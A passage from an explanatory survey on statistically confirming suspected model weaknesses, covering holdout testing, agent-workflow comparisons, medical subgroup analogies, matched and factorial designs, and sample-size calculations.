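To measure false findings, the researchers kept every property's labels in place and shuffled the errors 50,000 times within each set, so any finding had to be false. They compared JANUS with Benjamini–Hochberg at a 10% level, followed by the same holdout rule. The table gives the chance of at least one false finding at each stage.

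| Audit | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery | Benjamini–Hochberg, confirmed | JANUS, discovery | JANUS, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The confirmation stage removed 63% to 76% of the false alarms, depending on the audit and method. JANUS did worse than Benjamini–Hochberg in every audit, and worst on LongBench v2, where it had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. A lone property passes there if no decoy has a gap as large as its own. If each decoy has a 1% chance of having a gap that large, all 100 will fall short 37% of the time. With 1,000 decoys, the chance of a false confirmed finding fell from 8.4% to 3.7%.

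On the real results, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected the same six properties in the linked-table audit and none on the benchmarks. The decoys therefore offered no advantage over this standard test, and the reason to use JANUS is that it uses a second sample.

The drawback of testing on fresh cases is low statistical power. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property, present in half the cases, raised the error rate from 40% by a set amount. JANUS confirmed a true gap of 15 points in 8.7% of simulations of the linked-table audit, 9.7% for MuSiQue and 3.8% for LongBench v2. It reached 80% only when the gap was about 36 or 37 points in the first two audits and 46 or 47 in the third. The failure to confirm any weakness on the benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

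### SASST: testing a choice between agents

Developers of agents often use the same set of tasks to pick the best workflow and to find the kinds of task where it loses its advantage. Both conclusions can be due to chance. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called SASST that tests both conclusions together on new tasks.

SASST replaces regions with weights. A rule gives each task *i* a score *sᵢ* based only on features known before the agent starts, such as the length of the goal, the tools it needs or its permissions. If *dᵢ* is one workflow's success rate on the task minus the other's, the weighted advantage is

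weighted advantage = Σ *sᵢdᵢ* / Σ *sᵢ*

A rule that gives every task a weight of 0 or 1 picks out an ordinary region. Other rules change the mix of tasks less drastically. Suppose a workflow is 10 points better on 30 tasks with short goals and 20 points worse on 10 tasks with long goals. With equal weights, it is 2.5 points better on average. If the long-goal tasks count three times as much, it is 5 points worse.

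When some tasks have heavy weights, the result depends on fewer tasks. The effective number of tasks is (Σ *sᵢ*)² / Σ *sᵢ*², which in this example is 30 instead of 40.

The discovery tasks serve to choose the workflow and the rule that most weakens its advantage. SASST considers only rules that keep the effective number high enough, give no task too much weight, and stay within a set distance of the original mix. It freezes the chosen rule, including every cutoff, and applies it to the confirmation tasks. It also reruns the search on resampled discovery tasks to see whether a similar rule emerges each time. Every planned claim then receives one of five verdicts:

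| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The rule is stable, enough tasks support it, and the bounds that cover all planned claims at once support the claim |
| Not confirmed | The rule passes those checks, but the bounds do not support the claim |
| Failed discovery | No rule met the requirements on the discovery tasks |
| Failed feasibility | The frozen rule lacks enough support among the confirmation tasks |
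| Abstained | The tasks allow an estimate, but the rule is too unstable to reuse |

If a claim fails the feasibility check, the next step is to collect more tasks, whereas if the result is an abstention, the next step is to find better features for describing the tasks.

Xu and colleagues applied SASST to 80 tasks from τ-bench, where an agent uses tools to help a simulated user. The model Qwen3-8B attempted each task twice with each of three workflows. ReAct alternates reasoning and actions, Plan + Verifier adds a plan and a model that checks the actions, and Confirmation Gate asks for approval before irreversible steps. On the 40 discovery tasks, Plan + Verifier beat ReAct by 3.75 percentage points, or three more successes in 80 attempts. On the 40 confirmation tasks, the two workflows had the same success rate.

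The search for weak spots also failed to find a stable enough rule. SASST required a stability score of at least 0.60, and the best rule scored 0.37. The search had selected that rule because it made Plan + Verifier look weak on the discovery tasks, but under the same weights the workflow was 13 points ahead on the confirmation tasks, with a standard error of 14. Of ten planned claims, SASST confirmed none, failed to confirm two, and abstained on eight. On the same 80 tasks, a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, led to a different choice of workflow and different rules, but again no confirmed claims.

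These results do not show that the workflows are equally good. The zero difference had a standard error of 7.9 points, so Plan + Verifier could be 15 points better or worse. About two thirds of the paired attempts failed under all three workflows, so they could not favour any of them. In simulations with 40 confirmation tasks and an effective number of 20, close to that of the study's most heavily weighted tests, SASST confirmed a ten-point disadvantage only 3.9% of the time. Using 80 tasks with the same effective number raised this only to 4.35%, while using 200 tasks with an effective number of 100 raised it to 40%.

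To check that SASST can confirm a weakness, Xu and colleagues planted one in simulated results for 200 confirmation tasks. The procedure picked the right rule in 92.1% of trials and confirmed the weakness in 70.1% of those, or 64.6% of all trials. With no planted weakness, it reported one in under 2% of trials. The procedure can therefore find a weakness when there are enough tasks, although the control was a rerun with the same random seeds as an earlier one, so it was not fully independent.

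### How subgroup claims in medicine have fared

Clinical researchers have searched for subgroups of patients for decades, usually to find those who benefit most from a treatment. This search poses the same statistical problem as looking for a model's weak regions, and other researchers have counted how often the subgroup claims were later confirmed.

The survey *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach and colleagues, 2017) covers 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 randomised trials. Only 46 of the claims had a significant test for a difference between subgroups. Researchers had planned 13 of those 46 analyses in advance and had corrected one for multiple testing. They later retested five of the 46 claims in trials or meta-analyses and corroborated none. In the meta-analyses, every effect was closer to zero than in the original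 trial.

Five attempts are too few to estimate how many such claims are true. With zero successes in five, the 95% Wilson interval extends from 0% to 43%, and the five may not be typical. There is stronger evidence that such attempts are rare, since 41 of the 46 claims had none.

In *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024) examined 4,148 subgroup effects from 379 trials and found that only one trial had corrected for multiple testing. They rated the credibility of 94 of the 101 claimed differences as low or very low. A trial called ARTIST suggested that adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy might help stomach-cancer patients whose lymph nodes contained cancer. A second trial, ARTIST 2, tested this in such patients and found no difference.

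Even a planned subgroup comparison with a small p-value can mislead. Packer, Schiattarella and colleagues (2026), in *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights*, describe the PRAISE trials of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, for heart failure. The first trial found no overall benefit. But among patients whose heart failure did not come from coronary artery disease, the drug cut the risk of death by 46%, and the difference between the subgroups had a p-value of 0.004. The researchers had named this comparison in advance as the main one, and doctors had an explanation involving spasms in small blood vessels. The second trial, with the same dose, protocol and investigators, enrolled only such patients. Their risk of death was 9% higher with the drug, a difference that chance could easily explain.

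This case and several similar ones show that planning a subgroup and finding a plausible mechanism can't replace testing on a second sample. Packer and colleagues chose these cases to support their argument against elaborate subgrouping, so we can't tell from them how common such reversals are.

Doctors sometimes act on a suspected benefit without testing it in a new trial. Rashedi, Zahedi Tajrishi and colleagues, in *Replication and Impact of Positive Secondary Findings*, found 93 cardiovascular trials that missed their main goal but reported a benefit in a subgroup or on a secondary outcome. Only two of these led to follow-up trials, while results from 12 contributed to changes in professional recommendations. A trial can take years and thousands of patients, which partly explains why so few were followed up. A developer who needs another 50 questions or photos to test a suspected weakness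 has much less reason to skip the test.

### Does splitting waste data?

When a developer has few cases and a short list of regions fixed in advance, splitting the data leaves too little for either finding a weak region or confirming it. Suppose one of the 40 regions has a true error rate of 40% and the rest have 20%. A Bonferroni test on all 50 of the weak region's cases detects it 55% of the time. If the developer instead searches half the cases and tests only the region that looks worst on the other half, the chance of finding and confirming the weak region is about 40%.

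When the search is large, testing on fresh cases is more likely to confirm a real weakness than correcting for the search. The decision tree in the earlier example could have reported any of 9,120 regions. With a Bonferroni correction for all of them, a region of 50 cases needs 25 failures to pass, and a region with a true error rate of 40% gets that many only 10% of the time. If that region is instead fixed in advance and tested alone on 50 fresh cases, it needs 16 failures and passes 90% of the time. Nobody can say how many regions to correct for if a person found the region by browsing failures, or if a language model suggested it after reading them.

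A correction also leaves the size of the gap exaggerated, whereas the confirmation set gives an estimate that the developer can compare with the minimum gap. This holds only if the developer reports the result for every candidate, because reporting gaps only for the candidates that passed would bring back part of the selection effect.

One compromise is to split the data repeatedly. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in SIREN, a method for judging prompts after an automated search. SIREN freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a pool of questions that the search did not use. It divides the pool many times, each time using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. Every question can contribute to both steps, but never in the same split.

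SIREN estimates how well the selection rule performs on average, not how good one particular winner is. Applied to weak regions, it would estimate the average gap of the regions the search picks, so a developer couldn't use it to confirm that the model is weak in a specific region, such as snow. Its guarantee also requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, so it doesn't cover simply picking the worst region.

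Repantis and colleagues repeated their linked-table audit with 200 different splits of the same answers. They confirmed the long-chain weakness in all 200 splits, and the advantage of having the needed rows near the ends of the tables in 144. They treat these counts as a check on how much the result depends on the split, not as independent confirmation, because all 200 splits share the same 160 answers.

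Using the same cases to find a weakness and to measure it sometimes does little harm. In simulations by Xu and colleagues with 19 candidate rules and 2,000 cases, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 93.3% of the time when the same cases were used for both steps, and 94.4% of the time when the cases were split between them. With 500 cases, the figures were 91.3% and 94.4%. Reuse distorts the results most in small datasets, which are also the ones developers are most reluctant to split.

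A developer can often search all 2,000 cases without splitting them. If the search produces one candidate region, the developer can then collect new cases only for that region and its comparator.

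## How do targeted tests show what is causing the failures?

Suppose fresh photos confirm that a detector misses more stop signs in snow, but the developer doesn't know why. Snowy photos tend to be darker, snow can cover part of a sign, and snowy roads may be mostly rural ones where the camera sees signs from farther away. Each cause would need a different fix, and another random sample of snowy photos can't show which one is responsible because it would mix the same properties together. The developer needs targeted cases, in which the suspected property changes while the others stay the same.

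The same problem arises with driving policies. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPHINX* that two simulated drives can end in the same collision for different reasons. The policy may notice the other vehicle too late in the first drive and steer erratically in the second. Their system examines which parts of the image influenced the policy, how uncertain its decisions were and how its steering changed over time. A vision-language model then turns this evidence into a diagnosis, and a language model uses it to plan new scenarios. The diagnosis remains a hypothesis until runs with and without the suspected cause have different outcomes.

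A developer can get targeted cases by retrieving unused real ones, generating or editing them with a model, or building them in a simulator.

### Retrieving real cases

Real cases resemble the inputs the model will receive in use, but the search for them can favour easy or hard examples. In their study of people's guesses about a detector, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photos of an object by their similarity to each written guess. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched.

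CLIP tends to rank photos higher when they show the whole object in a typical view. The detector found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photos. Comparing retrieved photos with the whole class would therefore hide weaknesses. For skis, the detector did worse on the retrieved photos (62% against 74%). The researchers compared each retrieved sample with photos retrieved by the object's name alone, rather than with the whole class, so that a similar bias would affect both sets.

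The results also depend on how the search ranks photos, so this doesn't remove the problem. In a check on five descriptions, the researchers ranked photos by how much better they fitted the full description, such as "a giraffe with zebras", than they fitted the object's name alone. Among photos that matched the description, the detector's accuracy was 30% with this ranking and 47% with the original one. That difference is nearly as large as the study's 20-point minimum gap, although the main findings held under every ranking the researchers tried. The photos also came from the same test set that the search tools had used, and the paper doesn't mention removing any that participants had already seen. Any overlap would make the guesses look more accurate than they were.

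The participants saw 40 groups of photos from two search tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, and 20 groups of random failures. Three people described each group, which gave 180 hypotheses, and the researchers could check 136 of them.

| Source of the group | Hypotheses that proved correct | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 |
| Random failures | 35% | 6.7 |

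Only the difference between Domino and random failures was statistically significant.

A group that looked coherent was no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. Participants marked how many of the 20 photos in a group fitted their description, and for the two search tools this number had almost no correlation with the measured gap (0.08). When at least 15 photos fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. This is probably because the tools select failures. Suppose 200 photos show broccoli on pizza and the detector misses it in 20 of them. A tool that returns only those 20 produces a coherent group with an error rate of 100%, although the rate across all 200 photos is 10%.

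All three participants gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from the search tools, and for 30% of the groups they gave three different descriptions. A developer can check each description separately by retrieving photos that match it, but features that naturally occur together, such as snow and darkness, may still appear together in those photos. Separating the two with real photos would require snowy and snow-free photos in similar light, which takes a large collection.

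### Generating and editing cases

Generative models can produce images with combinations of properties that are rare in real datasets. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used Google's Imagen 3 to make 5,453 aerial images with 304 combinations of scene type, season and weather. The images often didn't match the instructions, so a second model identified the properties of each image. The researchers then edited some images to add examples of the rarer properties, with instructions to change one property and keep the rest.

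The researchers tested nine vehicle detectors, made by training three designs on three real datasets. All nine scored more than a point below the overall average on urban scenes, and seven did so on industrial scenes. These results don't identify the cause, because an urban scene combines tall buildings, shadows and closely parked cars. It is also unclear how well the generated scenes represent real ones. Adding real photos of the weak scene types to the training data raised the detectors' scores by up to 13.4 points, but the researchers measured those gains on the generated images.

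An edit can change more than the tester intended. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) compares a generator that changed only the requested property with one that also changed the object's size when it changed the drawing style. The paper measures each property's influence with an F-statistic, which divides the variation in the model's loss between values of the property by the variation within each value. With the accurate generator, F was 11.4 for size and 2.4 for style. With the faulty one, F was 3.6 for size and 7.1 for style, so a tester who relied on it would have wrongly blamed style.

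*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports rejection rates that suggest image generators favour familiar attributes, which makes it hard to produce images such as an animal with an unusual number of legs. The study also regenerates ordinary images with the same model, so that the ordinary and unusual images share the generator's look. A developer who adds snow to photos can likewise pass the snow-free versions through the same editor. Otherwise, the detector may be reacting to traces of the editing rather than to the snow.

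Edited text has similar faults. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that language models asked to change a text's meaning sometimes return it unchanged, or add new content that contradicts the rest. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four models classified pairs of reviews, each made up of an original and a version edited to reverse its sentiment. All four misclassified 83 (6.8%) of the reviews edited from negative to positive, compared with 1.4 to 3.4% in the other groups. The models' explanations mentioned leftover negativity or sarcasm, so faulty editing may explain these errors.

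### One misread image in a simulator

A simulator gives exact control over the properties it represents. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) introduced a programming language for describing traffic scenes and used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to render the scenes as images. They trained a car detector on 4,000 of these images and investigated one failure, in which the detector reported three cars in an image of a single car seen from behind at a slight angle.

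They wrote scenarios that kept most of this scene fixed and varied the rest at random, with 150 images for each. They then measured precision, the share of reported cars that were real. Precision was 33% for the original image and 83% on ordinary test scenes. If precision rises when a property varies, the property's original value probably contributed to the failure. If precision stays low, the failure doesn't depend much on that value.

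| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Position, angle and colour, slightly | 62.8% |
| Position, staying close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, with the same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| Position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, staying close with the same viewing angle | 52.4% |
| Position and car model, staying close | 58.6% |

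The first three results suggested that the car's model and colour mattered most and the background least. In later scenarios where the car could be anywhere on the road, letting the viewing angle vary raised precision from 58.9 to 67.5%. Keeping the car close instead lowered it from 58.9 to 52.4%. Among close cars, varying the model raised precision only from 53.1 to 58.6%. Fremont and colleagues concluded that car model, closeness and viewing angle all contributed, but that the model mattered little when the car was close.

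The evidence for parts of this conclusion is modest. The results compared in the later rounds differ by 5 to 9 points, and with 150 images per scenario the standard error of such a difference is roughly 3 to 4 points. No scenario varied colour alone, so its effect is unknown. The background also mattered more than it appeared to in the first round. Varying the car's model and colour gave 80.3% with the original background, but 61.3% when the background varied too. This 19-point difference is too large to attribute to chance, so the effect of changing the car depended on the background.

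The researchers then tested the diagnosis by replacing 400 of the 4,000 training images, retraining the model and measuring its precision on 400 ordinary scenes. Precision rose from 82.9% to 87.4% when the new images showed close cars at any angle, and to 84.0% when they showed close cars at a shallow angle. It fell to 78.7% when they were cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the misread image. The broader description of the failure therefore produced better training images than the narrower one or the single example. Recall, the share of real cars found, fell from 92.7% to 91.6% when the new images showed close cars.

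In a related experiment, the researchers replaced 5% of another training set with images of partly hidden cars. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on such scenes rose from 62.8% to 68.9% and did not fall on ordinary scenes. These precision figures varied by ±2 to ±6 points across runs, so the 4.5-point gain in the first experiment could partly reflect variation in training.

Simulator tests are biased mainly because a model may fail on rendered scenes for different reasons than on real ones. The game setup had 13 car models and 14 types of weather, and tests can't reveal a cause outside such settings. Testing some scenarios in the real world is a partial check. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a later paper on the extended language, mentions one study that tested the Apollo driving software both in a simulator and on a real track.

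### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two versions of a case that differ only in the suspected property. Suppose a developer takes 100 photos of stop signs and makes a snowy version of each. The detector misses 8 signs in both versions, 14 only with snow and 4 only without it. The miss rate is therefore (14 − 4)/100, or 10 percentage points, higher with snow. If snow made no difference, each of the 18 signs missed in just one version would be equally likely to be missed with or without snow, like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more heads in 18 tosses is 1.5%. A z-test that treated the 200 images as unrelated would give a p-value of 3.0%.

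Pairing adds precision only if the two versions tend to fail together. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, DeepSeek classified both reviews in a pair correctly 87.7% of the time. If its errors on the two versions had been unrelated, the figure would have been 87.9%. The pairs therefore gave about as much precision as the same number of unpaired reviews, although they still kept the subject matter the same across the two versions.

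Counting changes in only one direction brings back the selection effect. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) studies "skills", packages of instructions that an agent loads for a task. It defines a functional failure as a task on which the run with the skill fails and a reference run passes. If an agent solves a task half the time whatever it loads, a quarter of the comparisons will count as functional failures by chance. Another quarter will show the reverse, so a tester needs both counts to estimate the harm.

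A similar problem affects *Chartographer* (2026), which makes ten altered versions of each chart to test vision-language models. One of its measures includes only charts that the model read correctly in their original form. Some of those correct answers were lucky, so the model would score lower on the altered versions even if they were no harder than the originals.

### When two properties overlap

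Fremont and colleagues also compared sunny scenes at noon, where precision was 85.7%, with rainy scenes at midnight, where it was 72.8%. Because light and weather changed together, the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

Ordinary test sets have the same problem when two properties often occur together. Here is an invented example with 1,000 photos and two detectors:

| Condition | Photos in the test set | Detector A's error rate | Detector B's error rate |
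|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 400 | 10% | 10% |
| Rainy day | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Dry night | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Rainy night | 400 | 30% | 35% |

Detector A fails on 130 of the 500 rainy photos (26%) and 70 of the 500 dry ones (14%). Rain has no effect on it, but most of the rainy photos show night scenes, where it fails more often. A confirmation set with the same mixture would also show the 12-point gap for rain, and the developer might collect rainy daytime photos that don't improve the detector. Detector B fails more often only when it is both night and raining, yet the test set shows a 20-point gap for night and for rain.

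A factorial design tests every combination, usually with equal numbers of cases. Write *p* for the error rate in each condition. The main effect of night is its average effect over dry and rainy weather:

night effect = ½ [(*p*(dry night) − *p*(dry day)) + (*p*(rainy night) − *p*(rainy day))]

The interaction is the amount by which rain changes the effect of night:

interaction = (*p*(rainy night) − *p*(rainy day)) − (*p*(dry night) − *p*(dry day))

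Detector A has a night effect of 20 points, no rain effect and no interaction. Detector B has a night effect and a rain effect of 12.5 points each, and an interaction of 25 points. The repair for A is to train on more night scenes, and the repair for B is to train on scenes that combine night and rain. With 100 new cases in each condition, the interaction for detector B has a standard error of about 7.1 points, twice that of the main effects, so it is harder to measure.

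*Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) applies the same formulas to agents that repair code for AI chips. A new debugging method beat a baseline by 22.2 points with one model and 18.5 with another. Its main effect was about 20 points and the interaction was only −3.7, so the advantage didn't depend much on the choice of model.

Interactions become harder to interpret when a test varies more properties. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. It defines the three-way interaction as the actual result minus the sum of the baseline and the three separate effects. That remainder also includes any interaction between just two of the properties, so a large value doesn't show that all three are needed for the failure.

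The number of comparisons grows too. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) studies four factors and their six pairwise interactions on five benchmarks, which gives 50 effects. It uses the first round only to generate hypotheses, and requires an effect to recur at full scale and on held-out models and data. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) varies both the programming task and how explicitly it is specified, and instead adjusts its pairwise comparisons for the number made.

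Testers can run fewer cases by testing only some of the combinations. Five yes-or-no properties have 32 combinations, and 16 well-chosen ones are enough to separate each property's main effect from the interactions between pairs of properties. Sarkar suggests that eight are enough, but that is too few. In a plan with eight, snow might be present exactly when night and rain are both present or both absent, and testers couldn't tell its effect from the interaction between night and rain.

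Sarkar's experiments used large balanced samples instead, and tested the method on planted faults. One model learned to recognise shapes from images in which each shape had its own horizontal positions and only 5 of 40 orientations appeared. The analysis detected both faults, but it also found significant effects of size and vertical position, where nobody had planted a fault. By the paper's rule, these should count as misleading shortcuts too, though a simpler explanation for the size effect is that small shapes are harder to recognise. The analysis also considers one property at a time, so for detector B it would report effects of night and rain without showing that only their combination matters.

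### Testing explanations of agents' failures

Reading an agent's log may suggest why the agent failed, but it doesn't test that explanation. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that anyone who blames a failure on something earlier in the run should change it and let the agent continue from that point.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, change one of four inputs before an agent's run: the user's request, the written procedure, the context from earlier interactions or the description of the tools. They change each input in three ways, by removing information, adding something irrelevant or inserting an error, which gives 12 kinds of change. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, and then 12 altered versions of each task. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, which covers banking,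 consulting and legal work, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which covers work with software tools.

For the five models with detailed results, changes to procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's request did the most harm on Toolathlon. A cause found on one kind of task may therefore be unimportant on another. Removing information also changes the task, since the agent must now ask for it. If the agent fails, the developer still has to find out whether it didn't notice the omission or noticed but didn't ask.

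*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, keeping the suspected trigger and changing the rest of the task. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet correctly but stops without saving the required report. A language model generates the hypothesis that the agent fails to save required files after finishing a calculation. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that also require a saved file but use, for example, a database instead of a spreadsheet. It counts the proposed behaviour as recurring if it has run at least three siblings and the same error appears in at least two thirds of them.

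Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this test:

| Result | Explanations | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| The error recurred in no sibling | 48 | 40.3% |
| The error recurred, but in less than two thirds of siblings | 26 | 21.8% |
| The error met the two-thirds criterion | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three siblings were run | 25 | 21.0% |

So most plausible explanations of a single failure did not pass as general habits of the agent. Even for the 20 that passed, the test doesn't show that the trigger causes the error, because every sibling contains the trigger. An explanation that blames a particular trigger would also pass if the agent forgot to save its work on every kind of task. The criterion is also lenient, because the system runs each sibling up to three times and counts it if the error recurs even once. If an agent makes an error in 30% of attempts regardless of the task, the error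 will appear at least once in three attempts 66% of the time, and in at least two of three siblings 73% of the time. Running matching tasks without the trigger would show whether the error is more common when the trigger is present.

### SHIFT: where a model has got worse, and why

Sometimes a developer can't create new cases and has only records from two settings, such as the hospital where a model was trained and another where it is now used. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for this situation called SHIFT. It first tests whether the model has become much worse for any sizeable subgroup, then tests which variables could explain the decline.

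A model can do worse in a new setting because the mix of cases is different or because similar cases have different outcomes. A hospital may have more elderly patients, for example, or patients with the same records may return more often. Let *Z*₀(*x*) and *Z*₁(*x*) be the model's average loss on cases with properties *x* in the old and new settings, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the cases in those settings. The change in average loss is

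E₁[*Z*₁] − E₀[*Z*₀] = (E₁[*Z*₀] − E₀[*Z*₀]) + E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀]

The part in round brackets comes from the different mix of cases, and the last part comes from different outcomes for similar cases. SHIFT applies this split within subgroups.

Before running SHIFT, the user chooses a minimum subgroup size and the largest decline in performance to tolerate. The null hypothesis is that performance has not declined by more than this in any subgroup above the minimum size. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find a subgroup where performance seems to have declined and the other part to test it. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, it detected a subgroup with changed outcomes 56% of the time and one affected by a changed mix of cases 94% of the time.

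If this test finds a decline, SHIFT tests possible explanations in which only certain variables changed. For each explanation, the null hypothesis is now that it leaves no sizeable subgroup with an unexplained decline above the tolerance. SHIFT keeps every explanation that it does not reject at the 5% level. In large samples, it therefore keeps the true explanation at least 95% of the time, provided that explanation was among the candidates. But it can also keep false explanations, especially when there is little data.

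In one case study, a model trained to predict public health insurance coverage in Nebraska was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana data, where accuracy fell by 19.4 points. Demographic variables could explain the decline from both sources. Updating the model only for that subgroup, using only those variables, gave an ROC AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining it on everyone with all variables. The 95% intervals overlapped considerably (0.728 to 0.768 and 0.710 to 0.750).

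The other case study also checked the explanation. A model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital was 6.1 points less accurate at a second hospital, and 15.4 points less accurate for a subgroup that made up 42% of the patients there. The leading explanation was the recorded number of emergency visits. The researchers checked how the data had been prepared and found that this number had been extracted differently for the two hospitals. After they corrected it, the test no longer showed a significant subgroup decline from the changed mix of patients.

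## How many follow-up cases are needed, and what does a failure to confirm mean?

A developer who tests a suspected region on too few cases will usually fail to confirm it, even if the weakness is real. In the example with 40 regions, where the normal error rate was 20%, a test at the 5% significance level on 50 cases detected a true error rate of 30% only 43% of the time. The developer can calculate in advance how many cases are needed.

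### The calculation for one region

Suppose a model fails on 20% of cases in general, and treat that figure as exactly known. The developer suspects a region where the model fails on 30%, and wants a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. If the region is normal, only 5% of samples should reach the threshold for reporting a weakness, so the threshold must lie 1.645 standard errors above 20%. If the true rate is 30%, 80% of samples should reach it, so it must also lie 0.842 standard errors below 30%. With *p*₀ for the normal rate, *p*₁ for the suspected one and *n* for the number of cases, both conditions hold when

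*p*₀ + 1.645 × sqrt(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*) = *p*₁ − 0.842 × sqrt(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = [1.645 × sqrt(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × sqrt(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

For rates of 20% and 30%, this is (1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.458)²/0.1², or about 109 cases. If three candidates split the 5% level equally, each is tested at 1.67%. This raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.128, so each candidate needs about 153 cases.

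| True error rate in the region | Cases for a single candidate | Cases for each of three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29 | 40 |
| 30% | 109 | 153 |
| 25% | 419 | 592 |
| 22% | about 2,530 | about 3,600 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. The formula uses the normal approximation, which slightly underestimates that number here. An exact test on 109 cases requires at least 30 failures to confirm the weak region and has about 75% power, while one on 120 cases requires at least 32 and has about 81%. These case counts assume independent cases, so a developer with related cases needs to multiply the counts by the design effect.

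The test needs more cases if the developer must also estimate the normal rate. With equal numbers inside and outside the region, it takes about 231 cases from each, or 462 in total. Cases outside the region are often easier to find. If the developer uses four times as many cases from outside as from inside, the test needs only about 140 from the region and 560 from elsewhere.

To show that the gap exceeds a 10-point minimum, the developer must test against an error rate of 30% instead of 20%. Rejecting 30% takes about 136 cases if the true rate is 40%. If the true rate is exactly 30%, the test will reject it only 5% of the time, however many cases the developer collects.

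### "Not confirmed" and "shown to be no weaker"

A failure to confirm should reassure the developer more when the test has more power. Suppose the developer initially thought the region's error rate was equally likely to be 20% or 30%. If a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate fails to confirm the higher rate, the probability of that rate falls from 50% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or 17%. After a negative result from the 50-case test, it falls only to 37%. Repantis and colleagues confirmed 15-point gaps in fewer than 10% of simulations, so a negative result in audits as small as theirs hardly changes the probability.

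To show that a region is no weaker, the developer has to reverse the null hypothesis. Equivalence testing assumes that the difference is at least as large as some margin, then checks whether the data rule this out. *Equivalence* means that the difference is within the margin in both directions. For a suspected weakness, the relevant claim is usually *non-inferiority*, which means only that performance is not worse by more than the margin. The natural margin is the minimum gap. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses 2 points of accuracy and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human review.

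A confidence interval answers both questions. A 90% interval has a 5% chance of error on each side, so it corresponds to two one-sided 5% tests. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval. Here are four possible results from 120 fresh cases, with a normal error rate of 20%, a minimum gap of 10 points and 90% Wilson intervals:

| Failures | Observed gap (points) | Interval for the gap (points) | Conclusion |
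|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | −5 to +7 | No gap as large as the minimum |
| 30 | +5 | −1 to +12 | Inconclusive |
| 36 | +10 | +4 to +17 | A gap exists, but it may be below the minimum |
| 48 | +20 | +13 to +27 | A gap above the minimum |

Reporting only "significant" or "not significant" would make the first two results look the same, although only the first justifies dropping the candidate. With thousands of cases, there can be a fifth result, such as an interval from +2 to +4 points, where the weakness is real but too small to act on.

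Showing that a region is sound takes about as many cases as showing that it is weak. If its true error rate is 20%, the developer needs about 119 cases for an 80% chance of ruling out a rate of 30%. If the true rate is 25%, the developer needs about 500.

Published studies can end up between the two conclusions. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) compares two ways of organising AI models' work on the same 40 tasks, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. In two versions of the analysis, one arrangement did 10.0 and 9.6 points worse. The equivalence tests gave p-values of 0.50 and 0.47 because the estimates were almost exactly on the margin. The 95% intervals included both a much larger disadvantage and almost none.

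When the result is inconclusive, the developer can still report the largest gap that remains plausible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this by reporting the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would succeed, instead of setting a margin in advance. For the region with 30 failures in 120, that margin is 12 points, so the developer can say that the gap is probably below 12 points.

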